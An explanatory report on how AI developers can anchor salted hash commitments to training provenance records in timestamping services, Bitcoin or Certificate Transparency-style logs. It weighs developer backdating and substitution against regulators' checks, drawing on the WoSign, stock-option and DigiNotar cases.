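# Where to anchor AI provenance commitments: public transparency logs and confidential regulatory filings

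## Hash commitments and the ways a developer could cheat with them

A provenance record is a developer's written history of how it made an AI model: the training data, the code, the checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) and the amount of computation. Regulators, customers and copyright holders may later want to check the record, but the developer has commercial reasons to keep it private until then. To allow both, the developer can make a cryptographic commitment by computing a short value from the record and sharing only that value. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the value, but if the developer later reveals the record, anyone can use the value to check that it has not changed.

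A developer that keeps the hash value in its own files can change it without anyone noticing, so the value needs an anchor, a place outside the developer's control where somebody else records it. One option is a transparency log, a public list that is only supposed to grow, where others can catch the operator removing or changing an entry. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose fraudulent website certificates. The other option is a confidential filing, which a regulator keeps and the law protects from publication. Comparing the two requires knowing what the commitment does by itself and how a dishonest developer would still try to cheat.

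### What a provenance record contains

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, includes a form that shows roughly what such a record would contain. It has fields for the model's architecture and number of parameters, the main stages of training and the reasons for the key design choices. It also covers where the data came from, how the developer filtered it, how much of it there was, and how much energy and computation training used. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, may see the training computation to at least two significant figures, while national authorities see only its order of magnitude and companies building on the model do not see it at all.

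Developers that sign the Code fill in this form when they put a model on the market and keep old versions for ten years. They give parts of it to the AI Office only on request, so the only copy may sit on the developer's own servers for years. They also promise to protect it from "unintended alterations", but that wording doesn't cover deliberate ones.

Developers now have more reason to alter their documentation. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Code is still the main practical guide, since the Commission had not yet requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models when the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) was last updated in October 2026.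 Public documentation is no more reliable. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) points out that readers must take model cards, the fact sheets published with models, at face value because nothing stops a publisher from lying in them.

### Hashes and salted commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length, called the hash. SHA-256, a US NIST standard, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change to the input gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown input from its hash except to guess inputs and hash each guess.

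Collision resistance is the most important property here. Alamgir, Nejati and Bright (2024), in *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT*, define it as the infeasibility of finding two different inputs with the same hash. Such pairs must exist because there are more possible inputs than outputs, but a blind search for one would take around 2^128 attempts.

That assumption has a good track record, but no one has proved it. SHA-256 scrambles its input in 64 steps, and cryptanalysts measure their progress by how many steps they can break. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* describes its result as far from a threat to the full function. By 2026 researchers had practical collisions for 35 steps and a theoretical attack on 37. AI makes further progress somewhat harder to predict. In November, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising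 speculation about AI's ability* that cryptographers were organising in response to talk that AI could break encryption.

If the hash function's collision resistance were broken, old commitments would not immediately become insecure, because a cheat has to prepare both colliding inputs before committing. A developer who committed honestly in 2026 and wanted to substitute a different input in 2030 would have to find one that matches the existing hash, which is harder. But this only helps if an outsider can confirm that the commitment was made before the break.

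A plain hash of the record would already tie the developer down. It would hide the record poorly, though, if the contents are easy to guess. Take the training computation alone. According to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, the Commission treats 10^23 operations as the indicative line above which a model may count as general-purpose. Put the upper end at 10^27. With two significant figures there are 90 possible values for each power of ten (1.0, 1.1 and so on up to 9.9), and the range spans four powers of ten:

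90 × 4 = 360 possible values.

A rival who sees the plain hash of that number can hash all 360 candidates on a laptop in well under a second to find the match. Adding a few fields doesn't prevent this. If the developer hashes the computation together with the number of training tokens (two significant figures over three powers of ten, so 270 values) and the length of the run in days (one significant figure from 1 to 900, so 27 values), there are about 2.6 million combinations, which the laptop can still hash in a few seconds. A long free-text record is hard to guess, but anyone who obtains a leaked draft can hash it and confirm that it is genuine.

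The remedy is a salt, a long random string that the developer draws afresh and keeps secret. The commitment is

C = H(salt || record)

where H is the hash function and || means joining two strings end to end. The developer gives C to the anchor and keeps the salt and the record. To open the commitment later, the developer reveals both, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with C.

Cryptographers call such a commitment binding if the developer cannot open it to a different record. Collision resistance ensures this here, since a second valid opening would be a second input with the same hash. However, the salt needs a fixed length. Otherwise the developer could claim that the last few characters of the salt are the first few of the record, without changing the joined string.

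A commitment is hiding if C reveals nothing useful about the record. A 256-bit salt increases the number of candidates the rival has to try from 360 to 360 × 2^256. Collision resistance alone does not guarantee hiding, so the usual argument makes the stronger assumption that H behaves like a random function. Most practitioners accept that assumption for SHA-256.

Two practical failures deserve as much attention as the mathematics. A developer that loses the salt can never open the commitment, even if the record is genuine. The hash also covers exact bytes, so a spreadsheet re-saved in a newer program will probably no longer match, even if every figure is unchanged.

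### One hash for many items

Real provenance records run to millions of files, some enormous, but hashing them is practical. Meiklejohn and colleagues split large model files into one-gigabyte pieces, hashed each piece and then hashed the list of hashes. Hashing the roughly 2,276 gigabytes of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B this way took about 32 minutes on a 128-processor machine.

A hash of a list has a drawback when the developer wants to reveal one item only: the checker needs the hash of every other item to recompute the total. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing in pairs. Suppose the record has four parts, and the developer makes a salted commitment to each: L1 for the computation total, L2 for the data inventory, L3 for the code and L4 for the final checkpoint. Then

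P = H(L1 || L2), Q = H(L3 || L4), root = H(P || Q).

The last value, the Merkle root, commits the developer to all four parts at once, and it is the only value the anchor has to record. To open just the computation total, the developer reveals that figure, its salt, L2 and Q. The regulator computes L1, then P, then the root, and learns nothing about the data or the code. With a million items the developer would supply 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. (Transparency logs use the same trick, under the name of inclusion proofs, to show that an entry is in the log.)

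Each item needs its own salt. If all four shared one salt, opening the computation total would reveal that salt, and the regulator could then test guesses about the data inventory against L2.

An ordinary Merkle tree also makes it much easier to prove that an item is in the training data than that it is not. A novelist who asks whether a developer trained on a certain book will want proof if the answer is no. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a more elaborate structure, a zero-knowledge set, with which a developer could prove either answer without exposing the rest of the data.

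### A run of 8×10^24 operations

Suppose a developer finishes training a model and records a total of 8×10^24 operations. That is 20% below the threshold in *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 operations. The European Commission's consolidated text still has this original figure after the 2026 amendments. A model above the threshold counts as one with systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties. Two years after training, a regulator asks the developer to prove that its recorded total is correct.

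Besides the developer and the regulator, three parties have a role. A log operator runs the public list, if the developer used one. An independent auditor checks the opened record against the commitment and, with enough access, against the evidence behind it. The public, meaning everyone else who may rely on the answer, from customers to rival developers, normally sees only what is in the log.

An honest developer only has to open the commitment. Suppose a dishonest developer's true total was 1.2×10^25, above the threshold, but it wants the regulator to believe the total was 8×10^24.

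If the developer committed to nothing at the time, it can try backdating, which means making a commitment appear older than it is. When the regulator's letter arrives, staff write a new record with the lower figure, draw a salt, compute C and claim that C has existed for two years. The hash function doesn't prevent this, because a hash doesn't show when it was computed, and staff can put any date in the record before hashing it. The claim fails only if somebody outside the company can credibly establish when C first existed.

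Suppose instead that the engineers committed to the true figure on the day the run ended, and management now regrets it. Binding prevents anyone from opening that commitment to 8×10^24. The developer's only remaining option is substitution, which means making a second commitment to the lower figure and getting it recorded in place of the first. This requires a compliant log operator, a clerk with access to the regulator's filing system, or an intruder in either system. A strong hash function like SHA-256 doesn't prevent this attack, because the attack changes the anchor's stored record.

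Equivocation is a subtler way to cheat. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an internet standard for logs of this kind, defines it as a log service giving inconsistent proofs to the people who rely on it. Suppose the developer told investors about the larger run, because scale impresses investors, but wants the regulator to see the smaller one. A dishonest log operator can keep two versions of the list, identical up to that entry, and show one to the regulator and the other to everyone else. This is called a split view. A developer that just emails hashes to interested parties could do the same thing without an operator.

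If a developer substitutes a new entry for an old one, anyone who saved the old entry can detect the change. With equivocation, the developer shows different parties different versions of the list. Each party can compare today's list with last year's and find nothing wrong, because its own version has never changed. The parties can detect the fraud only by comparing their versions with each other.

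A developer can also cheat without tampering with the anchor by making several alternative commitments in advance (surplus commitments) and later opening whichever is convenient.

### A false record, perfectly anchored

A developer can cheat by committing to a false record from the start. Suppose a training run took 1.2×10^25 operations, but the developer records 8×10^24, then salts, hashes and anchors that record the same afternoon. When it opens the commitment two years later, the hash matches, the date is right, no one has replaced the entry and everyone has seen the same list, so every check succeeds even though the number is false.

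Anchoring a false statement does not make it true, whichever anchor is used. Birkholz and colleagues write in the standard that "registering a Statement only proves it was produced by an Issuer", the issuer being whoever signed it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of what blockchains can and cannot do for AI, also distinguish a record of provenance from a proof of provenance. They say that a blockchain preserves a wrong entry just as reliably as a right one. In their example, someone displays an AI-generated picture on a good monitor and photographs it with a camera that signs its images. The resulting file has a valid signature and credentials that identify it as an authentic photograph.

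Even a complete and truthful record may not let an auditor prove that a model came from the recorded data and code. Allen and colleagues argue that most training involves enough randomness that nobody can check a finished model by repeating the process. Schemes for verifying training try to reduce this problem but have drawbacks, and anchoring a commitment does nothing to reduce it.

A developer may also commit to a false total by mistake. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's in-house research service, describes two ways of estimating training computation, one from the hardware and one from the model's parameters. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached, known as utilisation. Suppose a developer used 230,000 chip-days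 on Nvidia H100 processors, each with a peak of roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the total is about 8×10^24. At 52%, it is about 1.03×10^25, which is over the threshold. The total is the least informative number in this calculation, so a developer that also commits to the chip-days, the measured utilisation and the method gives an auditor something to test.

Anchoring makes a false figure harder to defend, because the developer must choose it before knowing what the regulator will ask and cannot adjust it afterwards to fit new evidence. If each chip draws about 1.3 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling, a run of 8×10^24 operations at 40% utilisation uses roughly 7,200 megawatt-hours, and a run of 1.2×10^25 uses about 10,800. An auditor with the electricity supplier's invoices could probably tell those apart. Birkholz and colleagues make a similarly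 limited claim for transparency, that it does not prevent dishonest issuers but holds them accountable. Holding a developer accountable in this way requires outside evidence and somebody with the power to demand it.

Omission is harder to catch. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can choose not to register some or all of their statements. The EU threshold applies to cumulative computation, so a developer could truthfully commit to a first run of 8×10^24 operations and not disclose a further 3×10^24 spent on the same model. Every figure in the anchored record would be accurate, but the model's total of 1.1×10^25 would exceed the threshold. The auditor would have no commitment to open for the second run and would have to detect it by examining the chips and power bills.

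## Proving when a commitment was made

An anchor with a trustworthy date shows that a commitment existed by that date. This prevents backdating but doesn't show how much older the record might be. To show that the record wasn't made before some date, the developer has to include something in it that nobody could have known until then. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain that proving a document came after a given moment requires reporting an event nobody could have predicted, while proving it came before a given moment requires using the document to cause an event that other people can observe.

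Suppose the training run in the example lasted from 1 July to 30 September 2024, the developer anchored its commitment C on 1 October 2024, and the regulator's letter arrived on 1 October 2026. The anchor's date shows that staff did not write the record after reading the letter. But someone could have written down 8×10^24 as a budget in June 2024, before the run started, and the developer could now be presenting that budget as a measurement.

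To establish the lower bound, the developer adds a fresh public random value to the record before hashing it. The hash of the newest Bitcoin block would work, since nobody can predict it and anyone can later look up roughly when it appeared. If the value appeared at noon on 30 September and the anchor recorded C at nine the next morning, the developer must have computed C within those 21 hours.

This dates the hash more firmly than the contents, since a clerk could paste the new value into the June budget. Haber and Stornetta (1991) acknowledge in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* that if time can pass between writing a document and stamping it, the stamp is evidence only against backdating. The exception is when stamping is part of creating the document, as in their example of a telephone switch that cannot connect a call without data from the previous one.

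Training software could do something similar. A model starts from random weights, and the software could generate them from a public value that appeared on 1 July. The first checkpoint then cannot be older than 1 July, and an anchor on 1 October closes the other end. If the auditor also knows that the developer had 2,500 H100 chips, the dates limit the possible computation:

2,500 chips × 92 days × 86,400 seconds × 10^15 operations per second ≈ 2×10^25.

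That is the maximum at peak speed. At 40% utilisation the total is about 8×10^24, which is what the developer recorded. Reaching the true figure of 1.2×10^25 would have required 60% utilisation or another 1,250 chips, and an auditor could ask about either. The argument holds only if the final checkpoint descends from the first one, which the dates don't prove.

### Linked timestamps

An upper bound on when a commitment was made is only as reliable as the source of its date. The obvious source is a service that keeps a copy of each document and records when it arrived. Haber and Stornetta improve on this by having the customer send only a hash of the document, which the service returns with a signed date. The service no longer sees or stores anything private, but it can still collude with a customer and sign a false date.

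Their solution is to link each customer's certificate to the one before it. In answer to request number n, the service signs

(n, t_n, ID_n, y_n, L_n),

where t_n is the time, ID_n identifies the customer, y_n is the hash the customer sent and L_n is the linking data:

L_n = (t_(n−1), ID_(n−1), y_(n−1), H(L_(n−1))).

Once the next request arrives, the service also gives the customer the next requester's identity. Suppose C was request 5,000. Certificate 5,001, which belongs to a stranger, contains a copy of C. A regulator who doubts the date can ask that stranger for the certificate, then ask the holder of number 5,002, and so on until satisfied. The service couldn't put a different commitment in position 5,000 two years later without altering certificates that other people already hold or finding a hash collision. The service also can't issue a certificate dated next month, because that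 certificate needs data from requests nobody has made yet.

The remaining fraud is for a dishonest service, with accomplices posing as customers, to invent a chain of certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. The scheme also needs some real customers to keep their certificates. Its precision depends on how often requests arrive, because the links place C only between the previous request and the next one. If the service has one customer a day, the links can date C only to within a day or so, even if t_n includes milliseconds.

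Haber and Stornetta also propose a scheme without a central service, in which the hash determines a random set of k other users who sign and date it. If a fraction ε of users would lie, a cheat has to try about (1/ε)^k hashes to find one that selects only liars. With 10% liars and 20 signers, that is 10^20 attempts. They add that the cheat would also need a plausible document for that hash. A salted commitment removes this obstacle, because the developer can keep the same false record and change the salt until the hash selects only liars, so k should be larger for this use.

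Bayer and colleagues reduced reliance on other customers' files by combining many hashes into a Merkle tree and printing the root in a newspaper. Libraries keep newspapers on microfilm, so a forger would have to replace copies in many places. The date is accurate to about a day.

An old timestamp can stay valid after its hash function is broken if the owner stamps the document and its old certificate together, using a stronger method, before the break happens. Haber and Stornetta had suggested stamping the certificate alone, but a later paper corrects this because someone who can find collisions in the old hash function could still swap the document. A regulator holding only the commitment C therefore cannot properly renew the timestamp on a confidential provenance record. The developer has to hash the full record and salt again with the new function.

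### Timestamp authorities

A simpler and more common design relies on a trusted company, called a timestamp authority. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), an internet standard usually known as RFC 3161, defines how the authority answers requests. The developer sends C, usually with a random number for matching the reply to the request. The authority checks that the hash has the right length, adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it as a token. The authority never sees the record, and the token doesn't name the developer.

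A single dishonest party can falsify these timestamps. The authority can sign a token with any time it chooses, and anyone who steals its signing key can produce tokens dated 2024 that look exactly like real ones. The tokens are not chained to certificates issued to unrelated parties, so there is no such chain to expose a false date. The standard also lets an organisation run an authority for its own purposes, so a regulator has to check who signed the token, because one from the developer's own server would be no better evidence than a date the developer typed itself.

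A time-stamping authority can date a commitment very precisely. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better. A time-stamp token can include its margin of error. By default, two tokens show which came first only if their times differ by more than the sum of their margins. For example, tokens marked 14:00:00 and 14:00:01, each accurate to one second, could have been issued in either order.

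### A place in a log is not a date

A log operator can also act as a timestamp authority by signing the time at which it accepts an entry. A dishonest operator or a stolen key could again produce a false time, but the log makes it easier to detect. If the operator adds an entry in 2026 and dates it 2024, the entry still comes after everything the log accepted in between, and anyone who kept a checkpoint from 2024 can show that the entry was not in the log then. The signed time may be precise to the second, whereas saved checkpoints can only show that the entry was added between one checkpoint and the next.

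A log without signed times or dated checkpoints shows only the order of its entries. Entry 900 came before entry 901, but both could be from last week or from 2023. Birkholz and colleagues add that readers cannot assume statements were logged in the order their issuers signed them, unless the log's policy guarantees it. In their architecture, the registration time is when the service added the statement. If the developer signs its computation record on 1 October and a correction on 3 October, but registers the correction first, a reader of the log would take the uncorrected figure for the newer one.

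Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, has separated logging from timestamping. Its public log, Rekor, used to return a signed time with each entry. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains that the new version, whose public instance dates from October 2025, no longer does. The developer's software now fetches a timestamp from a separate authority, which can be Sigstore's public one or any other, public or private. The policy document for Sigstore's timestamp software, *tsa-policy.md*, keeps the requirement that timestamps be accurate to one second or better.

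A developer that anchors C in Rekor v2 therefore needs to keep both the log's inclusion proof and the timestamp authority's token. If it loses the token, it can still prove that C is in the log, but it would need other dated evidence, such as a witness's signature on a checkpoint, to show when C was added. Separating the log from the timestamp authority means that a dishonest log operator can no longer falsify the date alone, because a false date now requires a dishonest timestamp authority. But a token from a private authority that the developer controls gives the regulator no independent evidence of the date.

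### Bitcoin through OpenTimestamps

Bitcoin can date a commitment without relying on any single company. Its ledger is a chain of blocks, each containing the hash of the block before it, and computers called miners compete to add the next one. Each block's header contains an approximate time and the Merkle root of the block's transactions. Anyone who puts a hash in a transaction can later show that the hash existed by the time a miner made the block.

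Doing this for every document would be expensive, so the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd released OpenTimestamps in 2016 to share the cost. It works in four steps:

1. The developer's software sends a hash derived from the file to an aggregation server.
2. Every second, the server combines the hashes it has received into a Merkle tree and passes the root to a calendar server.
3. The calendar server collects these roots and puts a single combined hash into a Bitcoin transaction.
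4. Once a miner has included the transaction in a block, the developer downloads the list of hashes that leads from its file to the block header.

To check the date, a regulator repeats the hashing and compares the result with the header in its own copy of the Bitcoin ledger. The server operators can lose a proof or go offline, but they can't forge a proof. Miners set the time in the header. Todd estimates that this time is very likely right to within two or three hours, even if a sizable minority of miners cheat, and almost certainly right to within a day. Backdating C from 2026 to 2024 would be far harder, because the forger would have to redo the computing work behind every block since then and persuade everyone else to accept the new chain.

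OpenTimestamps is free to users because one Bitcoin transaction can cover any number of files. Peter Todd used it to timestamp 750 million files from the Internet Archive, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*. Dozens of companies also use it, according to slides from the free-software conference SFSCON (2025).

The main drawback is delay. A calendar server acknowledges a hash in about a second, but confirmation in Bitcoin takes a few hours. Until the developer downloads the finished proof, its evidence depends on the calendar server staying online. A developer that forgets to download it might find two years later that the server is gone.

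### Two records with the same date

None of these methods prevents surplus commitments, because a developer can date two contradictory records as easily as one. Todd discusses someone who wants to prove what a colleague wrote in a chat last year. A timestamp on the chat log helps only if the log's owner could not have foreseen the dispute, since otherwise the owner could have timestamped two versions. Haber and Stornetta make the same point when they call a document "tamper-unpredictable" if nobody had the knowledge or the motive to alter it until long after its date.

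A timestamp protects some parts of a provenance record much better than others, depending on whether the developer could predict what would be convenient to claim later. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is public law, so a developer knows during training which total would be convenient. It could timestamp one record with 8×10^24 and another with 1.2×10^25 on the same afternoon. But in 2024 the developer probably could not have guessed which novelist would complain in 2026, so a data inventory from 2024 that omits the novelist's book is fairly good evidence.

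### WoSign's Sunday certificates

In 2016, investigators caught WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, backdating certificates, partly because six of them contained timestamps from outside the company. Certificate authorities issue the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Many older certificates relied on SHA-1, a hash function that had become insecure. Industry rules banned new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016, and browsers enforced the ban by rejecting any with a start date after 2015. But the certificate authority chooses the start date itself, and the cryptography doesn't tie that date to the day of issue.

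Wilson's *WoSign issued SHA-1 SSL certs and backdated the issuance date* records that on 1 July 2016 Christiaan Ottow reported a problem with an automated service run by StartCom, a certificate authority that WoSign had bought. A researcher had changed one setting in a request and obtained two new SHA-1 certificates with a start date of 20 December 2015.

Mozilla's investigation report, *WoSign and StartCom*, found 62 WoSign certificates with that date, which was a Sunday. WoSign's staff issued certificates of this type by hand, almost always on working days and during office hours, and Mozilla could see their lunch break in the data. But the start times of these 62 were scattered across all 24 hours.

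That evidence was circumstantial, but six of the certificates also contained signed timestamps from Certificate Transparency logs, dated 10 to 28 days after the Sunday. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* explains that WoSign had to obtain each timestamp before signing the certificate containing it, so a certificate with a log timestamp of 18 January 2016 could not have existed in December. The log's signed timestamp set a lower bound on the certificate's signing date, as a fresh random value would in a provenance record.

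An upper bound on the issue date was much less useful. StartCom had issued a certificate with the same December start date to Tyro, an Australian payments company. The certificate appeared in a public log on 8 June 2016, the day after Tyro's previous SHA-1 certificate expired. The log entry proved that the certificate existed by June, but not whether StartCom had issued it in June or in December. Mozilla had to argue from other clues, such as the closure of StartCom's website for an upgrade on the supposed day of issue.

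Accounts differ on what WoSign admitted. The PKI Consortium (2016), an industry group, reported that WoSign first denied the charge and then admitted backdating 64 certificates. According to Mozilla's issue list, WoSign examined 64 certificates in its final report, attributed six to a software bug, conceded that two more were improper and defended the other 56 as issued in 2015. Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from both WoSign and StartCom, as it announced in *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates*. Under the terms Mozilla had proposed, the companies would have to put every certificate in at least two public logs to be readmitted, including one run by Google and one run by neither Google nor themselves.

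A regulator can avoid the difficulty of the Tyro case by treating a provenance record as no older than its earliest trustworthy anchor, whatever date appears inside it. This puts the burden of proving the record's age on the developer. The rule works best with a deadline for anchoring.

### Stock options and the two-day rule

A US rule change in 2002 shows how a reporting deadline can limit backdating. A stock option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price, normally the market price on the day the company grants it. A company can make the option worth more by waiting and then choosing a past grant date when the price was low. Under the old rules, executives could report a grant to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as late as 45 days after the company's financial year ended, so a grant early in the year could stay unreported for over 13 months. From 29 August 2002, they had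 to report within two business days.

Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, compared grants to chief executives before and after the change. They measured abnormal returns, which are a share's movements relative to what the wider market would predict. Before the change, shares lost 5.6% over the 30 trading days up to the grant date and gained 3.7% over the next 30. At comparable companies after the change, the loss and the gain were each about 1%, so roughly 80% of the pattern had disappeared. The pattern was absent when executives reported within one day of the grant and strongest when they reported at least four days after it.

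Their next study, Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimated how common the practice was from 39,888 grants between 1996 and 2005. If companies chose dates honestly, a share should do worse after the grant than before it about half the time. If a fraction p of dates are manipulated and those grants always show a better return afterwards, the share q of grants with a worse return afterwards is (1 − p)/2, which gives

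p = 1 − 2q.

So if only 38.5% of grants show a worse return afterwards, the estimate is that companies manipulated 23%. These are the results for grants at the market price with no fixed annual date:

| Grants | Estimated share manipulated |
|---|---|
| Before 29 August 2002 | 23.0% |
| After that date, all | 10.0% |
| After that date, reported on time | 7.0% |
| After that date, reported late | 19.9% |

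For grants of all types reported within one day, the estimate was 0.3%. The method also detects other tricks, such as granting options just before good news, but the near-zero estimate for promptly reported grants suggests that backdating accounts for most of what it detects.

The deadline worked because it limited how far a company could backdate a grant. Companies still declared their own grant dates, but, as Sen points out, nobody could backdate the day the SEC received the form. A company that reported on time could gain from at most two business days of hindsight. If a law gave AI developers the same deadline, the developer in the example, whose run ended on Monday 30 September 2024, would have to file its commitment by Wednesday 2 October. The EU Code's form allows a much longer delay because it is due only when the model goes on the market, which may be months after training.

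The comparison is limited because the SEC publishes these reports a day after receiving them, so some of the improvement may have come from public scrutiny. A confidential filing would limit the use of hindsight in the same way only if the regulator's receipt date is reliable.

Enforcement mattered too. Only 66% of grants met the deadline in the last four months of 2002, though this rose to 87% by 2005. The University of Michigan's *Executives continue to play dating games with stock options* describes a larger sample of more than 638,000 grants up to the end of 2004, in which executives reported nearly a quarter of the grants late and about 10% of them more than a month late. Heron and Lie quote a securities lawyer who said that the SEC had not acted against anyone for late filing alone since 2001. They recommended reporting on the day of the grant or the day after, with real enforcement.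 For provenance records, a regulator would also need independent evidence of when training ended, such as power use, because a developer that can choose the end date can also choose when the deadline period starts.

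## How Certificate Transparency fixes an entry in a public log

The log timestamps that exposed WoSign came from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that grew out of a worse failure at another certificate authority. In the summer of 2011 an intruder took over the servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch company whose certificates browsers accepted worldwide. The investigation report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), traced the break-in to 17 June and the first fraudulent certificate to 10 July, and identified at least 531 fraudulent certificates. Attackers used one of them, for Google's domains, to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran.

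DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July and revoked the fraudulent certificates it knew about. It missed the Google certificate, which was still valid when somebody posted its contents online on 28 August. Nobody could tell from the company's log files how many others there were, because the intruder controlled the servers that held the logs and had tampered with them. Suspicious entries still offered clues, but the absence of such entries didn't rule out more fraudulent certificates.

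Certificate Transparency moves the list of certificates outside the company that issues them. The DigiNotar hack motivated the system, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Certificate Transparency doesn't stop a certificate authority from issuing a bad certificate, but it lets the website's owner find out. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the current specification, notes that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. The existing logs accept only certificates, so an AI developer can't send its commitment to one of them, but somebody could build a log for commitments in the same way.

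### From submission to checkpoint

Before a certificate authority issues a certificate for example.com, it signs a draft with the same contents, called a precertificate, and sends it to several logs. Each log checks that the draft comes from a certificate authority it accepts, which keeps out spam. It then returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which contains the log's identity, the time in milliseconds and the log's signature. The SCT is a promise to add the entry to the log's Merkle tree within a fixed period, called the maximum merge delay. The certificate authority copies the SCTs into the final certificate and gives it to the website.

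Later, the log adds the entry to its tree, recalculates the root hash and signs a new checkpoint containing the tree's size, the root hash and the time. When somebody visits example.com, the browser checks the signatures on the SCTs against its list of trusted logs. It doesn't wait for proof that the entry is in the tree. An auditor, which may be a separate program or part of the browser, can afterwards ask the log for an inclusion proof.

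Laurie and colleagues treat a certificate authority's signature on a draft certificate as a binding intention to issue it, so logging a bad draft counts as issuing a bad certificate. The log must also keep the chain of certificates that shows who signed the draft.

### An inclusion proof with three hashes

Suppose a log of provenance commitments has eight entries, and the developer's commitment C, to its true total of 1.2×10^25 operations, is the sixth. The log hashes each entry separately, with a zero byte in front:

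L1 = H(00 || entry 1), and so on up to L8 = H(00 || entry 8).

It then builds a Merkle tree from these hashes, with the byte 01 in front of each pair:

P1 = H(01 || L1 || L2), P2 = H(01 || L3 || L4), P3 = H(01 || L5 || L6), P4 = H(01 || L7 || L8)

Q1 = H(01 || P1 || P2), Q2 = H(01 || P3 || P4)

R8 = H(01 || Q1 || Q2).

The tree has eight hashes along the bottom, four above them, two above those and the root R8 at the top. Before hashing, the log adds one first byte to entries and a different one to pairs of joined hashes, which prevents anyone from passing off a pair from the middle of the tree as an entry.

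The inclusion proof for C consists of L5, P4 and Q1. The regulator, who has C and a signed checkpoint with the root R8, calculates

L6 = H(00 || C)

P3 = H(01 || L5 || L6)

Q2 = H(01 || P3 || P4)

root = H(01 || Q1 || Q2)

and compares the result with R8. If they match, C is the sixth entry.

Each level of the tree adds one hash to the proof, so a log with n entries needs at most log2(n) hashes, rounded up. For a billion entries that is 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. Doubling the log to two billion entries adds only 32 bytes.

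### A consistency proof from an older checkpoint

An inclusion proof relates an entry to one checkpoint. To find out whether the operator has rewritten the list since then, the regulator needs to compare two checkpoints. Suppose the regulator saved the checkpoint that the log signed just after adding C, when it had six entries. With six entries, the tree is lopsided, and its root is

R6 = H(01 || Q1 || P3).

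Two more entries arrive, and the log signs R8. To show that the eight-entry tree extends the six-entry one, the log supplies Q1, P3 and P4. The regulator first joins Q1 and P3 and checks that the result is R6. This confirms that the two hashes describe the six entries the log had originally. The regulator then uses the same Q1 and P3, together with P4, to compute

H(01 || Q1 || H(01 || P3 || P4))

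and checks that the result is R8. Since both calculations used the same Q1 and P3, the first six entries must be the same in both trees. Laurie and colleagues give the maximum length of such a proof as one hash more than that of an inclusion proof, so 31 hashes for a billion entries.

Saving the old checkpoint takes almost no space. The sample checkpoint in Valsorda's 2024 slides, *Modern Transparency Logs*, is a few lines of text with the log's name, its size (109,482 entries), the root hash and the signatures.

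### Deleting, altering or inserting an entry

Suppose the operator helps the developer by replacing C with C′, a commitment to the lower figure of 8×10^24. This changes L6, and therefore P3, Q2 and the root. The operator can sign a checkpoint with the new root, R8′, and an inclusion proof for C′ will pass because C′ is in the new tree.

However, the consistency proof from R6 fails. To match R6, the operator has to supply the original Q1 and P3, since any other pair that gave the same root would be a hash collision. But the new tree has a different hash in P3's place, so the original P3 can't lead to R8′, and no three hashes pass both checks.

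If the operator deletes or inserts an early entry, every later entry moves one place along and the hashes above them change. The results for a regulator who saved R6 are as follows:

| Operator's change | New inclusion proofs | Consistency proof from R6 |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces C with C′ in sixth place | Fail for C, pass for C′ | Fails |
| Deletes entry 3 and closes the gap | Fail for entry 3, pass for the others | Fails |
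| Inserts an entry between 2 and 3 | Pass for all entries | Fails |
| Adds an entry at the end | Pass for all entries | Passes |

Checking inclusion alone would therefore miss an inserted entry, and would catch a substitution only if somebody still had C and checked for it. The consistency check catches all three kinds of tampering, even if the regulator has never seen any of the entries. The operator also can't avoid this check by cutting the log back to five entries, because a log that once had six can't legitimately have fewer.

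The saved checkpoint has to be recent enough to cover the entry in question. If the regulator's last checkpoint dates from when the log had four entries, its root is Q1. The operator can then replace C, supply the altered Q2, and pass the consistency check, because the first four entries have not changed. The developer and the regulator should therefore each save a checkpoint signed after C was added.

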